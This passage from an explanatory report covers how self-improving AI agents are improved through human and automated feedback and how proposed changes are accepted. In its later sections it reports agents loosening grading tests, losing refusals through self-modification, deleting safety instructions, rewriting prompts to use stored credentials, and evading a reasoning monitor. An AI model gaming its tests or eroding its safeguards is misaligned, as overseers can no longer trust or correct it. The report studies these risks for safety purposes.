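4. If its confidence is moderate or low and it has queries left, it writes a question to an expert. It can ask for the right decision, an explanation or a rule. The expert also sees its answers from step 2.
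5. It splits the expert's reply into separate rules and examples, and stores each one with a date.
6. It compares each new rule with similar old ones. It marks an old rule as "superseded" if the new one replaces it and as "potentially outdated" if the new one casts doubt on it. If it can't tell, it asks the expert.

He et al. give an invented example. Under an old rule, two Chinese names match only if they are spelled identically in Latin letters. An expert then says that "Zhang" can match "Zang" if the birth dates are the same. ARIA can't tell whether the old rule still holds for other names, so it asks.

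When a new case arrives, ARIA ranks its stored items by

score = validity × e^(−λ · age) × relevance,

where validity is 1 for a current rule and 0 for a superseded one, age is the time since an expert last confirmed the rule, and λ sets how fast old rules lose weight. If λ were 0.01 per day, a rule confirmed 100 days ago would keep 37 percent of its weight. A drawback is that a correct rule also fades if nobody has had a reason to confirm it. This time-based ranking made little difference in practice. In a test with 100 queries, removing it left the number of matches found unchanged and lowered the share of non-matches cleared by less than one point.

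### What the TikTok Pay test shows

The test used 11,846 real cases in date order, of which 156 were true matches. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that an agent found, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it cleared. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o, and the last two columns give the rates as approximate numbers of cases.

| Agent | Expert queries | Sensitivity | Specificity | Matches found | False alarms |
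|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no improvement | 0 | 0.705 | 0.654 | 110 | 4,050 |
| Reflexion | 0 | 0.769 | 0.690 | 120 | 3,620 |
| Random querying | 50 | 0.737 | 0.673 | 115 | 3,830 |
| ARIA | 50 | 0.801 | 0.715 | 125 | 3,330 |
| ARIA, labels only | 100 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 124 | 3,340 |
| ARIA | 100 | 0.833 | 0.742 | 130 | 3,010 |
| Fixed store of expert answers | 1,000 | 0.833 | 0.746 | 130 | 2,970 |
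| Uncertainty sampling | 1,000 | 0.872 | 0.785 | 136 | 2,510 |
| ARIA | 1,000 | 0.891 | 0.803 | 139 | 2,310 |

Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on its own errors, was the best of three automated methods at finding matches. ARIA beat it even with only 50 queries. But no amount of reflection would have revealed TikTok's policy on partial birth dates, so the comparison measures access to information as well as loop design.

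The agent with a fixed store of expert answers received rules, explanations and examples from an equivalent amount of expert help before the test began, but it couldn't ask about new cases or update what it had. With 1,000 queries' worth of answers, it found 10 more matches than Reflexion and raised about 650 fewer false alarms. ARIA found 9 more matches than the fixed-store agent and raised about 660 fewer false alarms. Very roughly, half of ARIA's advantage over Reflexion came from having the information, and half from choosing its own questions and keeping the answers up to date.

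An agent can also waste a small number of human queries. One that used 50 queries on randomly chosen cases did worse than Reflexion on both measures. Only 1 case in 76 was a true match, so a random set of 50 has about an even chance of containing no true matches.

At 1,000 queries, ARIA found three more true matches than uncertainty sampling, a difference that could easily be chance. It also raised about 200 fewer false alarms, which is harder to attribute to chance. ARIA's self-questioning therefore seems to help, but uncertainty sampling provided most of the benefit.

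Explanations and rules had a clearer effect. ARIA got almost the same result from 50 unrestricted queries as from 100 that could ask only for a label ("match" or "no match"), so each unrestricted query was about twice as useful. He and colleagues don't report how much longer the fuller answers took.

Extra queries quickly became less useful. Going from 50 to 100 queries avoided about 6.5 errors per extra query, so the answers must have helped with other cases too. Each extra query avoided 1.1 errors between 100 and 500 queries, and 0.5 between 500 and 1,000. The queries in that last range may have corrected little beyond the cases they were about, since ARIA adopts the expert's answer as its own in He and colleagues' examples.

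ARIA also made errors that it never asked about. With no limit on queries, it sent 3,121, about one for every four cases, and still missed 9 matches and raised about 1,390 false alarms. It was presumably confident about most of those decisions. Developers can train agents to ask at better moments, but ARIA relies on prompts alone.

In a second test, ARIA sorted 13,101 clauses from commercial contracts into 41 types. With a query budget of 2,000, it was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for uncertainty sampling and 50.0 percent for Reflexion. However, a language model with access to the dataset's correct labels played the expert, and no lawyer took part. The test is good evidence that ARIA can use accurate answers, but it provides little evidence of how ARIA copes with experts who are slow or mistaken.

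### Feedback collected during live support

ARIA interrupts experts with questions, whereas Airbnb collects feedback from staff as they do their normal work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system that suggests replies to customer support staff. (The "agent" in the title is the human employee.) The employee sees two suggested replies to each customer and records four things:

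- which reply is better, and by how much
- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind the reply were relevant
- what information was missing

Forty employees at Airbnb annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, and handled as many customers as colleagues who did no annotating. Human reviewers and an LLM judge compared the annotations with what the employees had sent, and the judge filtered out doubtful examples. Airbnb then retrained the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. An update took weeks, compared with three months under the old process, in which annotators worked from spreadsheets afterwards.

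| Measure (0 to 1) | Before | Old annotation process | Live annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Overlap with the sources staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Employees also used the suggested replies 4.5 percent more often than before. The gains are modest but consistent. However, the experiment compares two ways of collecting human feedback and has no version trained only on LLM feedback. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which favours models trained on those annotations.

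The LLM judge may have mattered as much as the live collection. When Zhao and colleagues turned off its filtering, the first three scores in the table fell to 0.670, 0.394 and 0.112, the same as the old process. An exact match on all three is odd, but if the figures are right, live annotation beat the old process on finding and citing documents only after the judge had filtered the data. The judge removed 14 percent of the examples used to train the search models and 35 percent of those used to train the writing model.

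Combining two kinds of human feedback also helped. In a separate experiment, training on the replies that employees clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that employees had also used raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the citation score to 0.137. Employees presumably checked a reply more carefully before sending it to a customer than when they were only comparing it with another.

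The fourth kind of annotation is the hardest to replace with a model, since a model can't point to a policy it has never seen. Airbnb doesn't use an LLM to produce these reports. In a test on about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5 percent of the reports employees wrote during the conversation and 63.9 percent of those they wrote afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to reviewers' agreement with the other three kinds.

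### Training on users' ordinary replies

Annotation still takes staff time. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid it by training an agent's weights on what its user says after each reply. A judge model reads the reply along with the user's response and votes several times on whether the reply was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward.

A response such as "you should have checked the file first" also tells the agent what to do differently. The judge turns it into a short written hint, and the system adds the hint to the original request. It then measures how much the hint changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent might have written:

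A = w · clip(log p(with hint) − log p(without hint), −C, C).

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely. The weight w is larger for tokens that the agent was already likely to choose. The clip function limits the log-probability difference to the range from −C to C so that one strange hint can't change the model too much. For example, if a hint raises a token's probability from 5 to 20 percent, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39, and a C of 1 reduces it to 1. Many responses contain no useful correction, so the training combines hints with the plain rewards.

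The researchers counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row. When three users shared one model, the agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions with both rewards and hints, 14.1 with rewards alone, and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that store memories without changing the model's weights needed 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the agent with both rewards and hints needed 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 that each memory system needed.

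Another model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the users, who had simple tastes. One disliked bold text and numbered lists, one wanted longer comments on homework, and one wanted phrases such as "well done!". The experiment therefore tests a way of using feedback but doesn't show that real users' replies would be as clear or consistent.

OpenClaw-RL is meant for personal agents, whose user is also the task owner. The online shop's refund agent serves customers, who will mostly thank it for approving a claim and complain when it refuses. Training the agent on their replies would teach it to approve more claims, whether or not they were fair.

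### The tax agent

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI built with Thrive Holdings, a company that buys and runs businesses. The system drafts tax returns for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Its users are accountants who are responsible for the result. They correct and file the drafts, so the filed returns provide an answer key without extra labelling. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works on the harness.

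| Who or what | Contribution to the loop |
|---|---|
| Accountants | Corrections, filed returns, and advice on which differences are real errors |
| Software | A comparison of each draft with the filed return, and groups of similar differences |
| Codex | A diagnosis, a proposed change and the test results |
| Engineers | Review of the change, decisions about the product, and release |

Suppose the agent often leaves out the number of days a client rented out a property, and accountants keep filling it in. The repeated corrections become a set of test cases. Codex looks for the cause, changes the code, and runs those tests and a wider set to check that nothing else has broken. Unclear cases go back to the product team, because an accountant may have changed a value out of preference or carried it forward from last year's return.

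The system handled 7,000 returns in its first season. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75 percent of their fields right, and six weeks later 86 percent did. The work became harder during the season, which makes the rise more impressive. But there was no comparison group, and engineers were improving the product throughout. Srinivasan and colleagues report that rental properties alone took about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight". The figures also come from interested parties, since OpenAI (2025) had announced a few months earlier that it was taking an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings.

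People still matter at both ends of this loop. If accountants overlook an error, it counts as correct in the filed return. Codex can also edit the grading program when the program counts harmless differences as failures, so without the engineers' review, Codex could raise the score by loosening the test. In *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for users of a supercomputing centre, experts' explanations likewise become tested harness changes, and people decide whether to approve each one.

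### Experiments that change only the feedback

An experiment to measure what people add would have to keep the agent, tasks and budget the same and change only who gives the feedback. Few experiments come close to this. Studies of automated loops sometimes remove people on purpose. *CoEvoSkills* (2026), for example, compared its method with a tool that normally has a person review drafts and choose test cases, but automated those steps so that no method had human help.

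In *Evo-Harness*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback while keeping Claude Opus 4.6 as both the agent and the model that revised the agent's harness. The table gives success rates on CL-Bench, which has 1,899 reasoning tasks graded against written criteria, and on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 software repair tasks.

| Feedback | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement loop | 29.5% | 63.7% |
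| The model's own judgment of its work | 28.0% | 61.7% |
| Pass or fail from an outside check | 29.9% | 67.3% |
| Detailed results from an outside check | 34.0% | 67.0% |

The agent did slightly worse after learning from its own judgment than it did without learning. Outside checks helped. On CL-Bench, they helped much more when the agent received detailed results instead of bare ones, but on the software repairs the difference was a single task. These results fit the earlier finding that models have trouble detecting faults they couldn't have avoided, but no version of the experiment used feedback from people.

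*GDPevo* (2026) compared three kinds of supervision on business tasks: correct answers, scores for the agent's own attempts, and the questions alone. Correct answers were the most reliable. But every agent improved with every kind of supervision, by up to 16.4 points, so learning without outside feedback isn't always harmful.

Other experiments compare written procedures, known as skills, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents either skills that people had written or the chance to write their own before starting. The human skills raised success rates by 18 to 25 points, and the agents' own skills lowered them by 8 to 12. Some of the agents' skills contained mistakes stated with confidence, and in other cases the agent never opened the skills it had written. The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the value of human skills, because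 its organisers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. But that wouldn't explain why the agents' own skills lowered success rates. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that self-written skills rarely improved accuracy on investment tasks.

The result changes when agents can test their skills. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated loop to revise each skill after testing it against a verifier. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the success rate was 45.5 percent without skills, 56.4 percent with human skills and 60.7 percent with the loop's. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports the same order, at 74.9, 81.2 and 85.2 percent. The human skills were not revised using benchmark results, as the loop's were, so these experiments don't show what people could have done with the same feedback.

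The overall average also hides large differences between subjects. In mathematics, the loop's skills scored 92 percent and human skills scored 40. Human skills led by 17 points in cybersecurity, 11 in finance and 10 in natural science. Each subject had only 5 to 14 tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, specialist work may depend more on procedures that a model can't discover by trial and error. Tao and colleagues say their method suits only tasks with reliable automatic scoring.

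An automated loop can also learn from human feedback that already exists. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used letters in which US regulators had asked companies to correct their filings, split into 6,099 separate requirements. Agents reviewed and revised the original filings without seeing the letters. A model then graded the results against the requirements, and the agents used the grades to improve their procedures for later filings. These agents met 28.0 percent of the requirements, compared with 24.3 percent for agents whose procedures stayed fixed, and cost 5.8 percent more. The gain is small, but it required no extra work from the regulators.

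In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), a language model playing an experienced coach wrote the "human" feedback given to a self-improving agent. None of these experiments compares real people with an LLM as the source of feedback for the same agent. They suggest that feedback needs to contain information the agent couldn't have worked out alone. A test result can provide this as well as a person can, if a suitable test exists.

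### When each kind of loop fits

Automation has the advantage when there is a reliable verifier, because the loop can test far more changes than people could review. In software and mathematics, the results of automated loops already match or beat human-written procedures. For the refund agent, a verifier can reliably check speed and whether a payment went to the right account, but not fairness.

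A mixed loop has an advantage when rules change, because a test written last year still checks for last year's policy. When He and colleagues removed ARIA's conflict handling in the 100-query test, ARIA found five fewer matches and raised about 345 more false alarms, which eliminated the benefit of the second 50 queries. But if the shop keeps an accurate policy document and the agent always reads the latest version, people may only need to maintain the document.

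Private knowledge has to come from people at least once. The shop's manager may know that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, which the agent could not learn by criticizing its own work. Once she has written it down, an automated loop can use it. The case for continued human involvement is therefore strongest when staff keep learning things that nobody has recorded.

Whether people should check individual decisions, as well as help improve the agent, depends partly on how much harm errors do. With 1,000 queries, ARIA took about 14 seconds per case, compared with 12 minutes for a human reviewer. But it missed 17 of the 156 true matches and wrongly flagged about 2,310 people. A match normally prevents someone from opening an account. Reviewers would need about 490 hours to check everyone ARIA flagged, compared with about 2,370 hours to check every case. That would protect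 the people it wrongly flagged but wouldn't find the missed matches. A company that can't accept those misses needs people to check some of the cleared cases too.

When volume is high, people can't review every case, but good human feedback is more valuable because a single rule settles more cases. With only 50 requests a month, staff could decide them all in a few hours, and the shop would have too few cases to tell whether a change to the agent had helped.

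## Deciding whether a change is an improvement

Each round of an improvement loop ends with a decision about whether to keep a proposed change. A higher score is a weak reason to keep it, because scores vary by chance and a change can raise the score while damaging something the score doesn't measure.

### The acceptance step

Take the coding agent's proposed exception for lost parcels. A careful acceptance step would go like this:

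1. Whoever proposes the change writes down, before any test, which cases it should fix and which it should leave alone.
2. Software runs the current and the changed agent on the same cases, several times each, because an agent can decide the same request differently on two runs.
3. Software also runs both versions on old cases that the current agent gets right, to see whether the change breaks any.
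4. A rule fixed in advance settles the outcome. The shop keeps the change, declines it if the evidence is weak, or reverts it if it does harm after release.
5. A held-out set gives the final estimate of the improvement.

*Self-Harness* follows much of this procedure with its two sets of test cases. It also repeats the runs, merges the edits that pass and logs the ones that fail.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for physical tasks, describes a model revising a coding agent's harness with and without such a test. When the loop accepted every revision, success on the training tasks rose from 42 to 47 percent and then fell to 34 percent by the eighth round. When it kept only revisions that beat the current version on the same cases, held-out success rose from 51 to 67 percent over 30 rounds. But that result needed 100 attempts per round. With five attempts, the final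 harness scored 47 percent, worse than the original harness.

The check on old cases matters because many edits fix one problem and cause another. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), most of the rejected changes had helped with the target problem but harmed cases the agent used to handle correctly. The system checked at most two old cases per round, so it probably missed some of this harm.

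### How chance picks winners

Suppose the coding agent proposes 20 edits that have no real effect, and the shop tests each one on 200 cases. If the refund agent gets half the cases right, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.54 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best-scoring edit will therefore look about 1.87 × 3.54 = 6.6 points better than the current agent, although it is no better. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. With 2,000 cases per edit, it would still be about 2.1 points.

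*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. It compared the loops' own scores with their true accuracy, measured on 600 cases that the loops never used. Loops that chose edits using 16 test cases finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy. With 256 test cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. For a newer model that started from a good instruction, scores on 16 cases rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

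It is more reliable to compare the two versions only on the cases where one is right and the other is wrong. A win is a case that only the new version gets right, and a loss is a case that only the old version gets right. If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely. Eight such cases would then include five or more wins 36 percent of the time, so five wins and three losses are weak evidence of an improvement. All eight would be wins only 0.4 percent of the time.

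*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this test to decide which edits to an agent's written procedures to keep. Under the usual rule, which keeps any edit that raises the average score, accepted edits made the agent fail between 2 and 46 percent of the items it had already solved. The paired test reduced that share in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and final scores were 8.7 points higher on average.

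Another version of the test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives each edit a starting value of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for every win and by 0.5 for every loss, and accepts the edit if the value reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the edit is no better than the current version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. In runs where no real gain was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes, of which 72 to 100 percent were useless or harmful, while this stricter test accepted almost none.

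But the 5 percent limit applies to each edit, so a loop that tries 100 useless edits could still accept about five. Strict tests also reject real improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments, none of the stricter rules reliably beat the usual one over a whole run, and on one task, using a paired test lost 7 to 12 points of the available gain. Their loops edited short instructions for simple tasks, so bad edits may have had less to break than in the procedures Wang and colleagues tested. It isn't yet clear when a strict rule is worth the lost gains.

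Measuring the result without bias is easier. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 cases that had not been used in any decision. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Detecting a gain of two or three points would take several hundred cases.

### AskALCF: experts' explanations as proposed edits

The support assistant in *AskALCF* uses documentation from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in the US to answer questions from the facility's users. A second system diagnoses why the assistant's answers fail, and experts repeatedly improve that diagnosis.

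Language models first check whether the passages the assistant retrieved were enough to answer the question, and whether the information exists anywhere in the documentation. Neither check includes the assistant's answer, so a bad answer can't bias the results. The first rule that applies in an ordered list of 28 then determines the cause.

| Cause | Evidence | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A tool or service failed | The platform |
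| Knowledge | The information is nowhere in the documentation | The documentation |
| Retrieval | The documentation has it, but the assistant did not find it | The search |
| Prompt | The answer breaks a policy, for example by describing the wrong system | The instructions |
| Model | The assistant had what it needed and still answered wrongly | The model |

Tool failures come first in the list so that an outage never counts as a bad answer. An LLM judge that can search the documentation then checks the assigned cause. It can overturn the decision only for seven kinds of rule, and people review its other disagreements.

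Three scientists labelled 150 cases with the correct cause and explained their corrections, and a fourth settled disagreements. A corrected label shows that the system chose the wrong cause, and the explanation suggests which rule, instruction or piece of evidence to change. A person then makes one limited edit to fix a recurring error, listing in advance the cases it should correct and the cases it should leave unchanged. The edit stays only if the first group improves and the second remains stable.

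The researchers also tested an edit that left the meaning of a prompt unchanged, to see how much the results varied without a real change. The assigned cause changed in 9 of 171 cases on one run and 11 on another, and only two cases changed in both. To count as an improvement, a real edit has to produce a gain larger than this variation.

In a separate experiment, a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of a new prompt. The assistant often asked users for details it didn't need, so the researchers rewrote its prompt and replayed 288 questions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant had originally asked 145 clarifying questions. It asked 128 when rerun with the old prompt and 101 with the new one, so the rewrite accounts for only about 27 of the 44 fewer questions. The new prompt also increased, from 4 to 9, the number of cases in which the assistant should have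 asked for a detail but didn't, so someone still has to decide whether asking fewer questions is worth the additional misses.

The researchers kept three of 12 real edits to the diagnostic system. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases. Across all 2,174 support turns (single answers in a conversation), the share that the system couldn't explain fell from 41.4 to 14.2 percent. Most of that fall came from repairing a check that had often returned no verdict. The fall also doesn't mean that users got better answers, because 198 of the turns that the old system couldn't explain turned out to have no failure.

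People approve every change that would affect users. Support staff review drafted replies to tickets, and the documentation's named owners must approve any new page, because the software's account cannot add one. No approved knowledge change had yet reached the live system. In an offline test, giving the assistant a new page on AI coding tools raised the share of relevant facts in its answers from 7 to 20 percent, but the test did not include the search step that a live change would depend on.

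### Whether a gain of 15 exceeds chance

A net gain of 15 cases could mean that 15 improved and none got worse, or that many changed in both directions. The system was wrong on 42 of the 150 cases at the start, so at most 42 could have improved, in which case 27 got worse. Even in that case, a split at least that favorable would occur only about 5 percent of the time if the old and new versions were equally good. The three edits together therefore probably improved agreement on these cases.

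But 98 of the 150 cases guided the edits, so the other 52 are a fairer test. Agreement on those rose from 35 cases to 40. If five cases improved and none got worse, a result that good would occur by chance 3 percent of the time. If six improved and one got worse, the figure would be 6 percent. The researchers also reverted one change after agreement on the evaluation cases fell from 72 to 66 percent, so those cases influenced at least one decision.

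A firmer judgment would require the counts of wins and losses on the 52 cases and several runs of the old and new systems. New cases would help even more, especially if several experts labelled each one, because about two thirds of the existing 150 had only one expert's label.

### Properties that nobody tests

An acceptance test can catch regressions only in what it measures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that had improved at ordinary tasks had also become less safe. It found this decline in safety, which it calls misevolution, after changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow.

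Absolute Zero updates a model's weights by training it on coding problems that it writes and solves itself. Every model tested was less safe after this training than before, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful requests and lost its caution about phishing sites.

Changes to the harness did similar damage. One coding agent spent three rounds fixing software and saved the strategies that worked. Its weights stayed the same, but its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Another system spent 20 rounds optimising its workflow on programming exercises, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow wrote three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers. The most detailed reply to a harmful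 request was often the most harmful.

Their simulated customer service agent resembles the refund example. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A shop that tests its agent once a month could miss such a sudden change for weeks.

Later work supports the main finding. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with two self-improvement methods. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99 percent to 70–75 percent within 500 training steps. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared personal assistants that could change their own harness with identical ones that couldn't. The self-changing assistants completed 47.2 percent of the final test tasks, and the fixed ones completed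 35.7 percent. Over the whole search for test tasks, the self-changing assistants had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, against 833 for the fixed ones. These figures overstate the usual risk, because the researchers revised the tasks to find ones on which only the self-changing assistant failed. As an example of how such failures can happen, one assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to.

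The remedies tried so far have only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score only slightly, from 59.5 to 62.8 percent. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before it acts. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, but it caught only about half of the harm done through tools the assistant had written itself, where the reasoning could look harmless.

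*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how a loop can lose protection even when its acceptance step includes safety tests and every change passes them. Suppose the refund agent has two instructions that each stop it from paying a refund into a stranger's account. Deleting one does no visible harm because the other still works, and the shorter prompt may even score slightly better. But the agent now has no backup if the remaining instruction fails.

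In one set of experiments, agents had four written safeguards against misusing another person's login, and the improvement loops kept proposing to delete one. Under the usual acceptance rule, five of six loops ended without adequate protection. A strict paired test prevented this, because deleting a safeguard barely affected the score in that environment. In a second environment, designed so that one safeguard got in the way of the work, deleting it did raise the score. All six harnesses stayed protected when each decision used 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection with 40, because the larger test could detect the gain.

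The loss of a safeguard can stay hidden until the model changes. One harness passed a harm check at every step and misused logins in only 2.5 percent of runs with its own model, but in 57.5 percent with a weaker one. Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions, the experiments show what an acceptance test lets through, but not how often loops propose such edits. The researchers recommend barring the loop from editing safety text, testing each version with one safeguard removed at a time, and repeating the safety tests whenever the model changes.

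### Human approval and automatic gates

A person who reads a proposed edit can notice things that a score can't show, and the reverse is also true. For the refund agent, the division would be roughly this:

| Bad change | Automatic test | Person reading the edit |
|---|---|---|
| New wording that scored well by luck | Can catch it, given enough cases | Has no way to tell |
| An edit that breaks a rare type of claim | Catches it if the old cases include that type | Catches it only by thinking of that type |
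| "Approve every claim under $20" | May accept it | Would see it at once |
| Deleting a backup safeguard | Will often accept it | Can see it, if they know what the text was for |
| New weights that make the agent less careful | Catches it if there is a safety test | Can't read weights |

A person reading the changes could also spot tampering like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but might miss other harmful changes. When So and colleagues ran a standard prompt optimiser, it left the wording of every safety rule unchanged. In two of three runs, however, it rewrote another part of the prompt into an instruction to log in with whatever credentials were stored. A reviewer who checked only the safety rules would have approved both versions.

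Reviewers also tend to approve more changes as they do more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Over the same span, requests for changes fell by half and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent.

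The reviewers may have been right to relax, since the coding agents received updates during those seven months and the study did not directly measure code quality. But several findings suggest that they relaxed out of habit. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, the changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments the most. However, 28 percent of reviewers became less approving.

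More proposals are likely to make this worse. If a loop produces 20 edits a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, reviewers need five hours a day to read them all. The shop can reduce the load by running the automatic tests first and showing people only the edits that pass. It could also occasionally include an edit it knows is bad and count how many of these get approved, which would measure review quality directly. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

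Releasing a change gradually limits the damage from errors that both checks miss. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises companies to test changes offline and release them in stages instead of letting agents modify themselves while in use, because a bad automatic update reaches every running agent at once.

### Unsettled choices

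**Which changes need approval.** Shao and colleagues propose automatic safety tests for every self-made change, and human review for any attempt to alter an agent's basic goals or safety constraints. This is a sensible start, but it depends on recognising such a change. The customer service agent drew a bad lesson from one good rating without any change to its goals. Reviewing every lesson would be hard, since a busy agent may save hundreds a day. The shop could require approval only before a memory becomes a standing rule, but the coding agent that lost its refusals was working from saved strategies much like the memories that would skip approval.

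**How often to refresh the held-out set.** Each time the loop uses a set of cases to make a decision, that set becomes a little less independent of the loop. Fresh cases restore the independence, but as ZayxShawn points out, an automated loop rarely has a steady supply of newly labelled ones. Hu and Tang drew new selection cases every round and saw no larger final gain, though they tested this in only one setting with three runs. The refund shop could reserve 64 of each month's 200 reviewed decisions for a final test and release them to the loop afterwards. That would leave fewer decisions to learn from, and 64 cases are too few to detect a small gain. The shop would also need to remove old cases when the refund policy changes, or the check on old cases would reject edits that follow the new policy.

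**Who may edit the tests.** A loop that can edit its own tests could loosen them, as with the tax agent's grading program. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions one design, RegenHarness, whose updater may not weaken the acceptance test, but nobody has evaluated that protection. Freezing the tests would preserve their mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let the loop report a suspect test and leave the decision to the task owner. If the owner corrects the test, the shop would have to rescore both the old and new versions, because a gain measured across two different tests could come entirely from the correction.

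## Why neither kind of feedback repairs a poorly specified task

An acceptance step compares two versions of an agent using tests and labels that someone must settle first, and in many tasks nobody has. The refund agent's instruction, "approve fair requests quickly", doesn't define "fair". Neither an LLM judge nor a hired reviewer can supply the owner's definition, however many decisions they check.

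### Two intentions that produce the same feedback

Suppose the shop's owner could mean one of two things by "fair". On the strict reading, every customer has the same 30 days to return an item. On the flexible reading, regular customers get a few extra days. The readings differ only for regular customers who are a few days late. Say their requests make up 10 percent of the total, or 1,000 a month. The other 9,000 requests would get the same label under either reading.

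Of 200 randomly chosen reviews, about 20 will therefore bear on the question (usually between 12 and 28). Bayes' rule shows how much each label contributes:

odds of "flexible" after the labels = odds before × the product, over all labels, of P(label | owner means flexible) / P(label | owner means strict).

Where the two readings agree, the label is equally likely under both, so it doesn't change the odds. Suppose the owner labels the late cases herself and makes a mistake 5 percent of the time. If she approves one, that label is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the flexible reading as under the strict one. Two approvals multiply the odds by 361, so she could settle which reading is correct by labeling two of the 20 cases.

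A hired annotator who has read only the owner's four words approves or refuses late customers according to his own idea of fairness. He would give the same labels whichever reading the owner had in mind, so his likelihood ratio is 1 on the disputed cases too, and even 20,000 of his labels would not change the odds.

An LLM judge that reads only the specification can do no better, except by guessing from common practice. If 70 percent of shops are strict, the judge can start with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the strict reading, but those odds will not change. The guess is sensible, but it is wrong for three shops in ten, and no one could tell from the judge's scores which shops those are.

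Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the general form of this problem for programs that infer what someone wants from their choices or demonstrations. Let R be a possible intention, written as a reward function. Let f(R) be the feedback that R would produce, and g(R) the behaviour that R calls for. The feedback is sufficient if, for every pair of intentions,

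f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If two intentions produce the same feedback but call for different behaviour, even unlimited data can't distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless when both call for the same behaviour. If the shop's regular customers never returned anything late, for example, both readings would lead to the same decisions and the owner wouldn't need to choose between them.

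Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous source inherits the ambiguity. In an automated loop, the judge's scores, its written criticism and the prompt that a coding agent rewrites in response may all come from the same four words, in which case more steps add guesses but no information about what the owner wants.

Even the owner's feedback can fail if she sees too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what an agent did, and gives an example in which, for any behaviour, some intention consistent with their feedback would make that behaviour optimal. If the review screen doesn't show how long someone has been a customer, the owner can't label regular and first-time customers differently.

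Assuming two readings is also a simplification, since most instructions leave several questions open. If "fair" leaves open ten unrelated questions that each affect 2 percent of requests, 200 random reviews will contain about four cases of each on average, with roughly a one in six chance that at least one question gets no cases.

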